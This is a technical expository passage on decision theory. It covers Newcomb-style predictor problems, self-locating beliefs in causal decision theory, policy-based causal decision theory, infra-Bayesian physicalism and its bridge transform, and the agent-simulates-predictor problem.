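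Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking "What if I used a different decision function?" The predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. If the agent imagines using another one, it must also imagine the predictor responding as though the original function behaved like the new one, which is also impossible.

### Might the agent be the simulation?

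If the predictor runs the agent's program, the program runs twice, and the agent may be unable to tell which run it is in. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, examines to what extent this uncertainty can lead a causal decision theorist to follow the ex ante optimal policy.

Suppose the agent gives probability one half to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it a thousand dollars. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars. The agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, because it considers only what its own action would cause in each case. But the calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the money the real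 one receives.

To study such reasoning in general, Cooper and colleagues divide a problem into states, each belonging to a dependant. A dependant is a part of the world whose policy $\pi_j=F_j(\pi_0)$ varies with the agent's own policy, $\pi_0$, and $F_j$ is called a dependence function. All the policies are mixed, so in each state the dependant in charge draws an action at random from its policy, independently of earlier draws. The action determines how likely each possible next state is. This continues until the problem reaches a final state with a known payoff.

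The agent's self-locating beliefs are its probabilities for being in each of these states. If all the dependants are exact copies, one rule for assigning them is generalised thirding:

$$P(s\mid\pi_0)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\#(s)\mid\pi_0]}{\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}[\#(s')\mid\pi_0]}.$$

Here #(s) is the number of times state s occurs, so the agent considers states more likely if it expects them to occur more often.

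For example, a predictor with 75% accuracy might toss a fair coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. The agent could then be in any of three states: making the real choice after heads, the real choice after tails, or the simulated choice after tails. Each state occurs half the time, so the agent gives each a probability of 1/3. The expected payoff from one-boxing is higher by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about 332,667 dollars.

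This figure is closely related to the score for whole policies. Before the game, the expected winnings are $251,000 for always two-boxing and $750,000 for always one-boxing, a difference of $499,000. The program makes 1.5 choices on average, and $499,000 divided by 1.5 is $332,667. An action's causal advantage is the rate at which the policy's score improves as the agent shifts towards that action, divided by the average number of choices the program makes.

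Let L(π₀) be the expected loss when every dependant responds to π₀. The main theorem says that, with suitable self-locating beliefs, causal decision theory permits π₀ if and only if

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0^+}\frac{L\big(\pi_0+\varepsilon(a-\pi_0)\big)-L(\pi_0)}{\varepsilon}\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

where a also stands for the policy of always taking that action. In other words, no small shift towards any action may reduce the loss at a positive rate. An optimal policy always passes this test, since otherwise a small shift would improve it. "Permits" here means that the policy is ratifiable given the beliefs the agent would have if it followed that policy.

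Which beliefs are suitable depends on the dependence functions. Some of these functions describe a dependant that samples the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responds to the samples. A function can be implemented this way exactly when the probability of each of the dependant's actions can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities (p and 1 − p if there are two actions) with no negative coefficients. For example, no such dependant can cooperate with probability 4p(1 − p) when the agent cooperates with probability p. It would have to defect whenever all its samples were defections, because it never cooperates when p = 0. At p = 1/2 all the samples would sometimes be defections, but the dependant is supposed to cooperate for certain.

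A dependant can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as desired by taking enough samples. As the approximation improves, the best policies for the approximate problems approach those for the original problem.

If the function is also differentiable, the agent doesn't need to imagine any simulations. Cooper and colleagues give each dependant a weight $\rho_j$ and, for each action a, a response $\tau_j(a)$ such that, for small ε,

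$$F_j\big(\pi_0+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi_0)\big)\approx F_j(\pi_0)+\varepsilon\rho_j\Big(\sum_a\pi'(a)\,\tau_j(a)-F_j(\pi_0)\Big).$$

The agent then multiplies the expected count for each of the dependant's states by $\rho_j$ before working out its probabilities. When it imagines being dependant j and taking action a, it imagines the response $\tau_j(a)$.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues test their methods on a harder twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Her twin Theodora chooses twice, with a drug preventing her from remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Rescaled to losses, Dorothea's payoffs are:

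| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 0 | 0.6 |

If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

Writing the formula in terms of both p and 1 − p removes the minus sign, so Dorothea can picture this as Theodora running three simulations of her on each occasion. Theodora then does what the majority of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

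If she is real, cooperating adds 0.4 to her loss. If she is a simulation, cooperating matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then reduces her expected loss by 0.4F(p), so the average reduction over all cases is 0.8F(p)p(1 − p). The two effects balance when 6 × 0.8F(p)p(1 − p) = 0.4, or at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88.

Defecting for certain is also stable. The other two simulations then agree, so a single simulated choice can't change the majority and only the real cost of cooperating remains. For the same reason, cooperating for certain is not stable. The true expected loss is 1 − [2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²]/5, which gives:

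| Probability of cooperating | True loss | Permitted by causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0.665 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.561 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.583 | No |

The theory permits the optimal policy, p ≈ 0.88, as the theorem guarantees, but it also permits the worst policy, p ≈ 0.36. An agent that stops at the first ratifiable policy it finds could therefore do very badly. To choose the best of the three ratifiable policies, it would have to compare their scores as whole policies, and if it can do that, it no longer needs the self-locating beliefs to find a good policy. Those beliefs are useful for justifying the policy to a causal decision theorist who is already following it.

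In another version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and $F(p)=\sqrt{0.8p+0.1}$. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce a square root, but the weights still work. With a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, Dorothea thinks she is herself with probability 0.8/4.8 = 1/6. She would lose 0.4 by cooperating if she is herself and gain 0.12 if she is Theodora, so cooperating reduces her expected loss by 5/6 × 0.12 − 1/6 × 0.4, or about 0.033. The best policy is always to cooperate, with a loss of 0.42.

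The approach can fail when a dependence function jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, causal decision theory rules out the only optimal policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable if the agent gives zero probability to states that can't occur, gives positive probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and believes that its action influences what such a copy does. They also show that the dependants' separate draws must be independent.

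### Letting the policy cause the prediction

Barnett wants to keep causal reasoning without asking the agent to doubt which run it is in. His policy-based causal decision theory uses the graph drawn above but replaces the function's output with a physical object, the agent's policy. In the decision problem D, let $\pi_{D,a}$ be the policy of taking action a. The agent chooses the action that minimises

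$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid do(\text{Policy}=\pi_{D,a})\big].$$

The losses for Newcomb's problem are again 0.011 and 0.989. The supposition is no longer impossible, since a program could have contained different code. Schwarz suggests much the same remedy when he asks why functional decision theorists don't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to such proposals has less force here, because if the predictor copied the agent's code, changing the code changes the copy by ordinary causation.

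The theory requires identifying the policy with a physical object, and Barnett chooses the earliest one that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. The state of the early universe may have determined what the code would be, but it didn't implement the code, so the agent can't treat that state as something it controls.

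He applies this rule to a variation on the computer virus case from Soares and Fallenstein. After the researcher has copied the trading program's source code, but before deciding whether to release the virus, the program may rewrite itself to always refuse to pay. Causal decision theory treats the probability of release as a fixed p. The loss is then p if the program rewrites itself and 2p/3 if it doesn't, so it leaves itself as it is. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

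Barnett says that Soares and Fallenstein thought even an agent choosing its policy causally would fail here, because it can no longer influence the researcher's copy. He answers that the policy is the original code, from which the copy came. An agent that sets this code to refuse also changes what the researcher finds in the copy.

An agent that chooses a policy in this way can still doubt that it has always followed the best plan. Barnett imagines a gym membership that costs 600 dollars and is worth 550, with a discount of 100 dollars for anyone who registered last year. The best plan was to register and then join, but the agent doesn't remember registering and assigns only a probability p to having done so. Barnett counts two policies as different only if they differ on the present choice, so joining is worth 100p − 50 dollars, and the agent joins only if p is at least one half.

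The rule is less clear when the agent's code is a product of nature. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion helps produce the agent's decision to smoke. If the lesion counts as part of the system that implements the policy, the agent will imagine controlling it and refrain from smoking. Barnett thinks the lesion only influences the policy, but he admits he has no general way to distinguish influencing a policy from helping to implement it.

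### When do two processes compute the same function?

Policy-based causal decision theory looks for a common physical origin rather than the shared function that functional decision theory looks for. Barnett describes two cases that distinguish the two theories. In the first, a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that follows it. In the second, the professor asks the students to build an agent using their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. In both cases, the two agents then play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

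Functional decision theory recommends cooperating in both cases. Policy-based causal decision theory recommends it only in the first, where the writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy. In the second, each agent treats the other's code as fixed and defects, so each gets a loss of 2/3 instead of 1/3. That is a lot to lose if each agent knows that the other is running the same algorithm. Barnett accepts the larger loss because he thinks that calling the agents "logical copies" leaves out how they came to match.

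Functional decision theory avoids this loss, but it needs a test for when two processes compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the processes to differ in design, as two calculators might, and take no position on what a computation is. The philosopher William MacAskill also raises the question of when two processes compute the same function in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, one of the few public responses to the theory from academic philosophy.

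Simple tests of whether two processes count as the same give wrong results. If the processes must give the same output for every possible input, a simulation that matches the agent perfectly in front of the boxes fails if it would play a different move in some chess game. If they only have to agree on the present input, a machine that always prints "one box" passes whenever the agent one-boxes, even though it would have printed the same thing for a two-boxer. To exclude the machine, we have to ask what it would have printed if the agent's function had given a different output, and the theory can't yet handle that kind of supposition.

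Barnett cites a more careful test from David Chalmers, under which a physical system implements a computation if the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Under this test, not every object implements every program. A predictor that runs the agent's code step by step passes, but one that reaches the same answer by a shortcut or by studying the agent's childhood does not. Yudkowsky and Soares want to include those predictors too, as long as they represent the agent's decision function accurately.

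Schwarz raises the opposite objection, that functional decision theory treats too many choices as linked. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the man miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, his father would probably have had none. So according to the theory, the man should have children, although he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

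A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike. The father and every earlier ancestor would need the same reason for having children, but the first ancestor had no such reason and would have stayed childless. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be only likely, so the situation can arise. Barnett's theory avoids the conclusion if the son's decision procedure began with the son. If he inherited it from his father, its earliest implementation may be older than the father's choice, in which case the theory does not avoid the conclusion.

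Dependence functions make sameness a matter of degree. Cooper and colleagues need to know only how a dependant's policy varies with the agent's, and their method allows for a copy that labels the same actions differently. The machine that always prints "one box" has a constant dependence function, so it gives the agent no reason to one-box. However, someone still has to supply the function, and Cooper and colleagues let it reflect whatever the agent's policy is evidence for. If a smoker's policy is evidence of a lesion, a modeller could make the lesion a dependant too, and the best policy would then be to give up smoking.

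## Newcomb's problem stated in terms of running programs

Functional decision theory asks what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give, and nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, instead uses hypotheses that leave the output of the agent's own program open. The agent can therefore suppose that its program one-boxes just by setting aside the part of the hypothesis in which it two-boxes.

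Kosoy's main motive, which had little to do with predictors, was to have hypotheses that describe the world from the outside, with the agent as one of the things in it. In Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described an AI whose hypotheses all concern what its own camera will show. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, that AI has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. This is because "every pixel is black" is a very simple event in the AI's terms, though in terms of physics it is a complicated event involving one unremarkable object. An agent with the hypotheses Kosoy wanted finds itself by looking for places where the world runs its program.

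### Programs and physical states

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. The space of computations, $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$, contains every way of assigning an output to each program. Most of these assignments give at least one program the wrong output, such as 54 for a program that computes 7 × 8. Let Φ be a finite set of physical states, each of which is a whole history of the world. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of boxes and another in terms of particles.

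A hypothesis Θ is a supracontribution on Γ × Φ, meaning a set of contributions that the agent judges by its worst member. The set must contain at least one complete probability distribution. For example, the world might contain only one program, the agent's, and one physical fact, whether the closed box is full.

| Answer of the agent's program | Closed box |
|---|---|
| One-box | Full |
| Two-box | Empty |

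Θ contains every contribution that gives positive probability only to these two rows, including certainty of the first row, certainty of the second, and every mixture of the two. Excluding the other two rows imposes the consistency condition. This condition relates a program's output directly to a physical state, so the model doesn't have to compare each of the agent's actions with a stored prediction. The condition also doesn't specify whether the predictor filled the box before or after the agent chose.

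Filan asked how much of the work of linking the answer to the box falls to the modeller. Kosoy replied that the prior should include every kind of link, with more weight on simple ones, and that evidence then narrows them down. This moves the difficulty about suppositions into the prior. If a hypothesis allowed only "smoke, lesion" and "refrain, no lesion", it would have the same form as the table above, and the agent would give up smoking. Nothing in the formalism marks this link as spurious, so the agent has to learn that the other two combinations are possible.

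### Which programs does the world run?

The next step rests on the idea that the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program given a different output. In the two-row example, a different answer goes with a different box, so the world runs the agent's program. This is true even if the predictor made its forecast by a shortcut or by studying the agent's childhood. Barnett's test for a shared computation excludes such predictors, but this test includes them as long as the box varies with the answer.

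To make this precise, let α be a set of assignments, a subset of Γ, that the physical facts leave possible. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the physical facts settle that output, and the world runs the program. The bridge transform takes Θ and returns a supracontribution Br(Θ) on triples (y, α, x), where y is the true assignment, α is what the physical facts leave possible, and x is the physical state. A contribution ω belongs to Br(Θ) if it passes two tests:

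1. It gives positive probability only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, the following procedure yields a member of Θ: replace each y with s(y), delete the triples in which the new assignment is not in α, and then drop α from those that remain.

In symbols, the second test is

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi\;(s\times\mathrm{id}\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\omega\ \in\ \Theta\quad\text{for every } s,$$

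where $(s\times\mathrm{id}\times\mathrm{id})_*$ makes the replacement, χ makes the deletion, and pr drops α.

The triple (one-box, {one-box, two-box}, full) treats a full box as compatible with either answer. Suppose s changes "one-box" to "two-box". The new answer is still in α, so nothing is deleted, and dropping α leaves "two-box, full". Θ excludes that row, so the triple fails. The triple (one-box, {one-box}, full) passes. After the same change, "two-box" is not in α, so the triple is deleted, leaving the zero contribution, which belongs to every supracontribution. Similarly, an empty box goes only with the set {two-box}, so both rows determine the program's answer.

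The transform also handles predictors that make mistakes. Suppose the box is full with probability r if the program one-boxes and 1 − r if it two-boxes, where r is at least 1/2. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for a single program with two possible outputs, the transform's maximum probability that the world doesn't run the program is one minus the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions assign to any event. Here it is 2r − 1, so the program may fail to run with probability at most 2(1 − r). For a predictor with 75% accuracy, this maximum is one half. Cooper and colleagues imagined a predictor with the same accuracy that simulates the agent if a coin lands tails and fills the box at random if it lands heads. The agent therefore isn't simulated half the time, which matches the transform's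 maximum, although the transform uses no information about how the predictor works.

A physicalist agent doesn't count copies of itself, however. It asks only whether the world runs its program on a given input, whereas Cooper and colleagues' agent works out how often it would expect to be the simulation. Kosoy defended this approach to Filan with the example of two servers running the same AI. If the servers are in different rooms, they seem to be running two copies. It is less clear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is running one copy or two, and she doubts that any general definition could distinguish the two cases.

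### Losses and policies

The loss L(y, α) depends on the programs' outputs and on which of those outputs the physical facts determine. It doesn't depend directly on the physical state, because different hypotheses may describe that state in different terms. For example, an agent that cares about somebody's suffering has to care about whether the world runs a certain computation.

A selfish agent cares about the inputs its own program receives. Suppose that after opening its boxes, the agent either says "thanks" or says nothing. If the world would differ depending on the program's response to finding a million dollars, then the world runs the program on that input, so the agent finds a million dollars. The loss is 0 if the agent finds the million and 1 if it doesn't.

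| Program's choice | Closed box | Next input on which the world must run the program | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | "One-boxed, found a million" | 0 |
| Two-box | Empty | "Two-boxed, found a thousand" | 1 |

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program's outputs agree with that policy. Let ζ(i) be the prior probability of hypothesis $\Theta_i$. Since each hypothesis has its own physical states, the agent applies the bridge transform to each one separately, drops the physical states, and then mixes the results:

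$$B=\sum_i\zeta(i)\,\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i),\qquad L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\max\big\{\mathbb{E}_\theta[L]\ :\ \theta\in B,\ \mathrm{supp}\,\theta\subseteq C^\pi\big\}.$$

Here $C^\pi$ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which the program agrees with π. Under the two-row hypothesis, only the first row remains if π one-boxes, and only the second if π two-boxes. The losses are 0 and 1 respectively, so the agent one-boxes. Kosoy and Appel proved that the physicalist losses equal the ordinary infra-Bayesian ones for every causal hypothesis, if the agent is selfish and any computer it consults gives true answers. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the resulting agents as following functional decision theory, and points out that causal decision theory would have required a definition of time or of cause.

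Kosoy and Appel defined "agrees with π" to require agreement only on inputs whose earlier actions the program really produces, in runs that the world really performs. Requiring agreement on every possible input would include false memories, such as a diary in which the program two-boxed every day for a year. If the agent's choices on such inputs counted, it could never trust its own memory, and so could never learn from experience. A similar clause covers false reports from the agent's computer. Under this definition, a one-boxer's choice in a predictor's simulation counts if the simulation starts from a plain description of the boxes, but not if it starts from the diary. Kosoy and Appel called the definition tentative because they had only one small result in its favour.

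So far π has been a free variable, although a program's code already determines its policy. To score a piece of code G, Kosoy and Appel compare the policy it implements, $G^*$, with policies drawn at random from a baseline distribution ξ:

$$g(G\mid\xi;\zeta,L)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\big].$$

They call g the physicalist intelligence of G. The loss includes the agent's code, $\ulcorner G\urcorner$, because the agent's program must be identified to determine which policies agree with it or what a selfish agent experiences. If ξ gives one-boxing and two-boxing a probability of one half each, a program that one-boxes scores one bit because only half of the baseline policies do as well. A program that two-boxes scores zero because every baseline policy does at least as well.

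### Why the agent can't put a probability on its own answer

The bridge transform tests whether the world runs a program by moving probability from one of the program's possible answers to another and checking whether the hypothesis allows the result. This test works only if the hypothesis leaves room for the move.

For example, suppose the box is full whatever the program answers, and nothing else in the world depends on the answer. If the hypothesis leaves the answer open, it allows certainty of "one-box, full" and also certainty of "two-box, full". The triple (one-box, {one-box, two-box}, full) now passes the test, so the program need not be running, as expected.

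Now suppose the agent gives each answer a probability of ½, so that the hypothesis is a single distribution together with everything below it. Take a distribution over triples that has a total of 1 and gives probability t to the triple that just passed. When s changes every answer to "two-box", this t moves to "two-box, full", which already has probability ½, the most the hypothesis allows. The new probability is at least ½ + t, so t must be zero. Every complete distribution in the transform therefore has the world running the program, although nothing in the world depends on it. The same argument applies to any single distribution and any number of programs. A Bayesian who used the bridge transform would conclude that the world runs more or less everything, and could not distinguish a predictor from someone who had filled the box in advance for every visitor.

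Probabilities also spoil the evaluation of policies, as they did with a single distribution in the closed-box problem. They lead the agent to favour whatever it thinks it is least likely to do.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* relies on the same assumption when it models an agent that measures a quantum system. The agent is completely uncertain about its own policy and assigns no probabilities to the possible policies. Given each policy, it uses the Born rule, the standard rule of quantum mechanics, to assign probabilities to the results of each kind of measurement, but it assumes nothing about how the results of different kinds of measurement are correlated.

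### When the simulation counts as the agent

Since hypotheses relate physical states to the outputs of whole programs, they can represent problems that the step-by-step model could not. One is the transparent-box problem in which a perfect predictor fills the large box if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A physicalist hypothesis lists the state of the box for each of the four policies. If the loss depends on the money the real agent receives, the losses are correct, and pseudocausality is not needed.

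A selfish loss causes a problem, though. In the 2021 version, a selfish agent with several copies considers only the loss of its best-off copy. Suppose the agent would two-box on seeing a full box. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, which reveals what the agent would have done with a full one. By the theory's definition, the world has then run the agent's program on the input "full box", so a copy of the agent counts as having seen a full box and taken both. The table, derived here from the 2021 definitions, uses the finer scale, on which \$1,001,000 has loss 0.

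| Policy | What the world runs | Real winnings | Selfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{21}$ | Sees full, one-boxes | \$1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | Sees empty, one-boxes; sees full, two-boxes | \$0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | Sees empty, two-boxes; sees full, two-boxes | \$1,000 | 0 |

The selfish agent prefers to two-box when the box is full, because it counts money won in a simulation as its own. Kosoy and Appel noticed that simulated agents could incur losses in this way under pseudocausal hypotheses. They expected that an unselfish loss function could avoid the problem, for instance one that counts only copies outside any simulation. But the modeller would then have to specify which copies are outside a simulation, a distinction the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

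### Predictors that respond smoothly to probabilities

In everything above, the program gives a definite answer. Kosoy later proposed a way to evaluate agents that randomise. Agents that learn by sampling need to do this, because the imagined opponent could change the world's behaviour at exactly the points a deterministic agent would sample. Randomising prevents this as long as the agent can ignore very improbable results, but if the world runs enough copies of the agent, some copy will get even those results.

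Her remedy is to score each policy leniently. A policy with a high loss gets a low score if it is close to another policy with a low loss. Leaving out the parts of the definition that concern learning, the lenient loss is

$$\tilde L(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\big[L(\pi')+d(\pi,\pi')\big],$$

where d is the total variation distance. For one choice between two actions, d is just the difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the first action.

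In Death in Damascus, always staying in Damascus has a loss of 1. Going to Aleppo with probability 1/4 has a loss of 0.625, and the distance between these policies is 0.25, so the lenient loss of always staying is 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875. Choosing the city with a fair coin still has a loss of 0.5 and is still the best policy.

The leniency is harmful if the predictor reacts abruptly to small changes in policy. Suppose it fills Newcomb's closed box only for agents that are certain to one-box. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.99 then finds the box empty, and its true loss is nearly 1. But its policy is only 0.01 away from one with a loss of 0.001, so its lenient loss is at most 0.011. A learner that comes within 0.01 of the lowest lenient loss could stop there and never receive the million.

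Kosoy suspects that this can't happen with a smooth predictor. She conjectures that if the predictor's behaviour is Lipschitz in the agent's policy, then the behaviour her rule recommends converges to the optimum of functional decision theory with enough repetitions. "Lipschitz" means that a small change in the agent's probabilities changes the predictor's by at most a fixed multiple of that amount.

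A single decision shows why smoothness helps. Suppose that moving a distance d changes the true loss by at most Kd, with K at least 1. Then a policy's true loss exceeds the optimum by at most K times as much as its lenient loss does. A learner whose lenient loss is nearly optimal therefore has a nearly optimal true loss too. In Death in Damascus, K is 2. The conjecture, however, concerns agents that are still learning, and it has no published proof.

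### Programs the agent would rather not run

The most serious objection to the 2021 theory is that it restricts what an agent can want. When the box is full whatever the program answers, the bridge transform allows both a triple in which the world doesn't run the program and one in which it does. In general, the transform never rules out that the world runs a program, so an agent can be sure that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy told Filan that this is because any description of the world may turn out to be coarse. There could be something smaller than quantum fields, running programs that nobody knows about.

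Suppose an agent wants the world not to run the program of a person in pain, and assigns a loss of 0.9 if the program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out that the program is running somewhere, so its worst-case loss is 0.9 whatever it does, and it has no reason to prevent the suffering. In effect, the theory allows only losses that stay the same or fall as the world runs more programs, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. It implies that, for a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death and an extra copy never does any harm. An agent that cares about other people can't rank any future below the destruction of everything it cares about, and it can't object to a predictor that tortures the people it simulates.

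Most people think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the strangest and most controversial part of the framework, and that she didn't understand it well. She and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. They also considered accepting the consequences. Another suggestion was that no agent can be certain its death is final, so an apparent preference for death could reflect hope for what comes after. None of these helps someone who wants to give an agent ordinary human preferences.

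*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the transform. The old version, now called the "liberal" bridge transform, includes every contribution that passes the two tests. The new "conservative" transform starts with the contributions in which the physical facts leave as much open as possible, and adds only what is needed to form a valid hypothesis. Roughly, it treats a program as not run by the world unless the hypothesis implies that it must be. The two-row example gives the same result as before, because the box determines the answer in both rows. When the box is always full, the conservative transform gives the definite result that the world doesn't run the program, so an agent can now prefer that the program not be run.

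The change also allows more selfish losses, because the agent no longer has to use the loss of its best-off copy. In the transparent-box problem, averaging over its copies would give losses of 0.001 for $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$, 0.5 for $\pi_{12}$ and 0.4995 for $\pi_{22}$. Using the loss of its worst-off copy would give 0.001 for $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$, 1 for $\pi_{12}$ and 0.999 for $\pi_{22}$. Under either rule, the agent would one-box when it sees a full box.

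In exchange, the new transform loses a property called refinement. Under the liberal transform, learning more can only rule out possibilities. Under the conservative one, an agent that faces an always-full box and doesn't yet know its program's answer is sure that the world doesn't run its program. If it then learns that the answer is "one-box", it must conclude that the world does run the program, which it had ruled out. Kosoy, who now calls the theory formal computational realism, thinks the old principle is still partly true of learning, because an agent can find out that the world runs a program but can't confidently find out that the world doesn't.

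Little is known about how physicalist agents learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest remaining gap in the theory, because there is no settled definition of regret for such agents and no bounds on it. Kosoy expects simple guarantees where an experiment would reveal which hypothesis is true at little loss to the agent, but she and Appel had not proved any when she spoke to Filan. The agent in the two-row example one-boxes because the modeller gave it the two rows, and no one has yet proved that it would have learned them by playing the game.

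## An agent that can compute the prediction

A physicalist hypothesis relates a program's answer to the contents of the box, regardless of how the predictor made its forecast. But the predictor's method matters when the agent can repeat it. Suppose the large box is closed, but the agent knows the predictor's program and has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run that program before choosing and find out whether the box is full, but this extra computing power leaves it with less money. This problem, usually credited to Gary Drescher, is called "agent simulates predictor".

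### How the agent reasons its way to two-boxing

The predictor is too weak to run the agent's program, but it can reason about the program in general terms.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the prediction, so it knows what the closed box holds.
2. If the box is full, two-boxing brings \$1,001,000 and one-boxing \$1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing brings \$1,000 and one-boxing nothing.
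3. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the prediction turns out to be.
4. The predictor can follow the first three steps without running anything expensive. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

The agent leaves with \$1,000, a loss of 0.999 on the finer scale. The prediction is correct, so the consistency condition holds. A weaker agent that knew only that the prediction would match its choice could have taken one box and received \$1,000,000.

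*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns this story into a proof, using a model by Vladimir Slepnev. Both parties search for mathematical proofs. The agent has more computing power and can search through every proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The predictor can search only proofs up to some large length N, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is a stronger system, and it proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true.

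The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof of two-boxing or no proof at all. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest (\$1,001,000, \$1,000,000, \$1,000 and \$0), looking for a proof that one of its actions leads to that payoff. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

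The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can prove its result by writing out the whole run. Suppose the box is full. Peano arithmetic then proves that two-boxing leads to \$1,001,000, which is the first item on the agent's list, so the agent two-boxes. Suppose instead that the box is empty. Peano arithmetic then proves that two-boxing leads to \$1,000. It can't prove that either action leads to more, because the agent would then take that action and get less, which would mean Peano arithmetic had proved a falsehood. So the agent two-boxes again. ZFC can prove all of this in a short proof, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

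If the two parties swap proof systems, the agent gets \$1,000,000. The agent now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, while the predictor searches every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't complete the predictor's search, but it can quickly prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. From this it proves that one-boxing leads to \$1,000,000. It can't prove that anything leads to more, so it takes one box. The predictor can prove this by tracing the agent's finite run, so it fills the box.

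A comment on the proof points out that Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the losing agent has no proof that its predictor is reliable, and perhaps it should two-box. The commenter still finds the result worrying. The agent proves "if I take one box, I get nothing", which is true only because the box is empty, and it never proves "if I take one box, I get a million".

### Settling the policy first

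An agent that can compute the prediction is in much the same position as one that can see into the box. Let $\pi_{ij}$ again be the policy of taking $i$ boxes after learning that the large box is empty and $j$ after learning that it is full, where the agent now learns this by calculation.

| Policy | If it computes "full" | If it computes "empty" | Predictions that would be correct | Loss under a correct prediction |
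|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing | 0.001 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | Two-boxes | One-boxes | None | Undefined |
| $\pi_{21}$ | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | 0.001 or 0.999 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing | 0.999 |

The losing agent never compares these policies. It learns the prediction, holds it fixed and compares two actions, which amounts to following $\pi_{22}$. An agent that compares the policies before running the simulation chooses $\pi_{11}$, because only that policy guarantees the million. It has to be willing to leave a thousand dollars behind if it calculates that the large box is empty. It would then take only the large box, so a prediction of two-boxing would be false.

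The agent must also choose $\pi_{11}$ by reasoning that the predictor can follow. If the agent runs the simulation, thinks for a week and only then decides to one-box, a weak predictor may already have given up and left the box empty.

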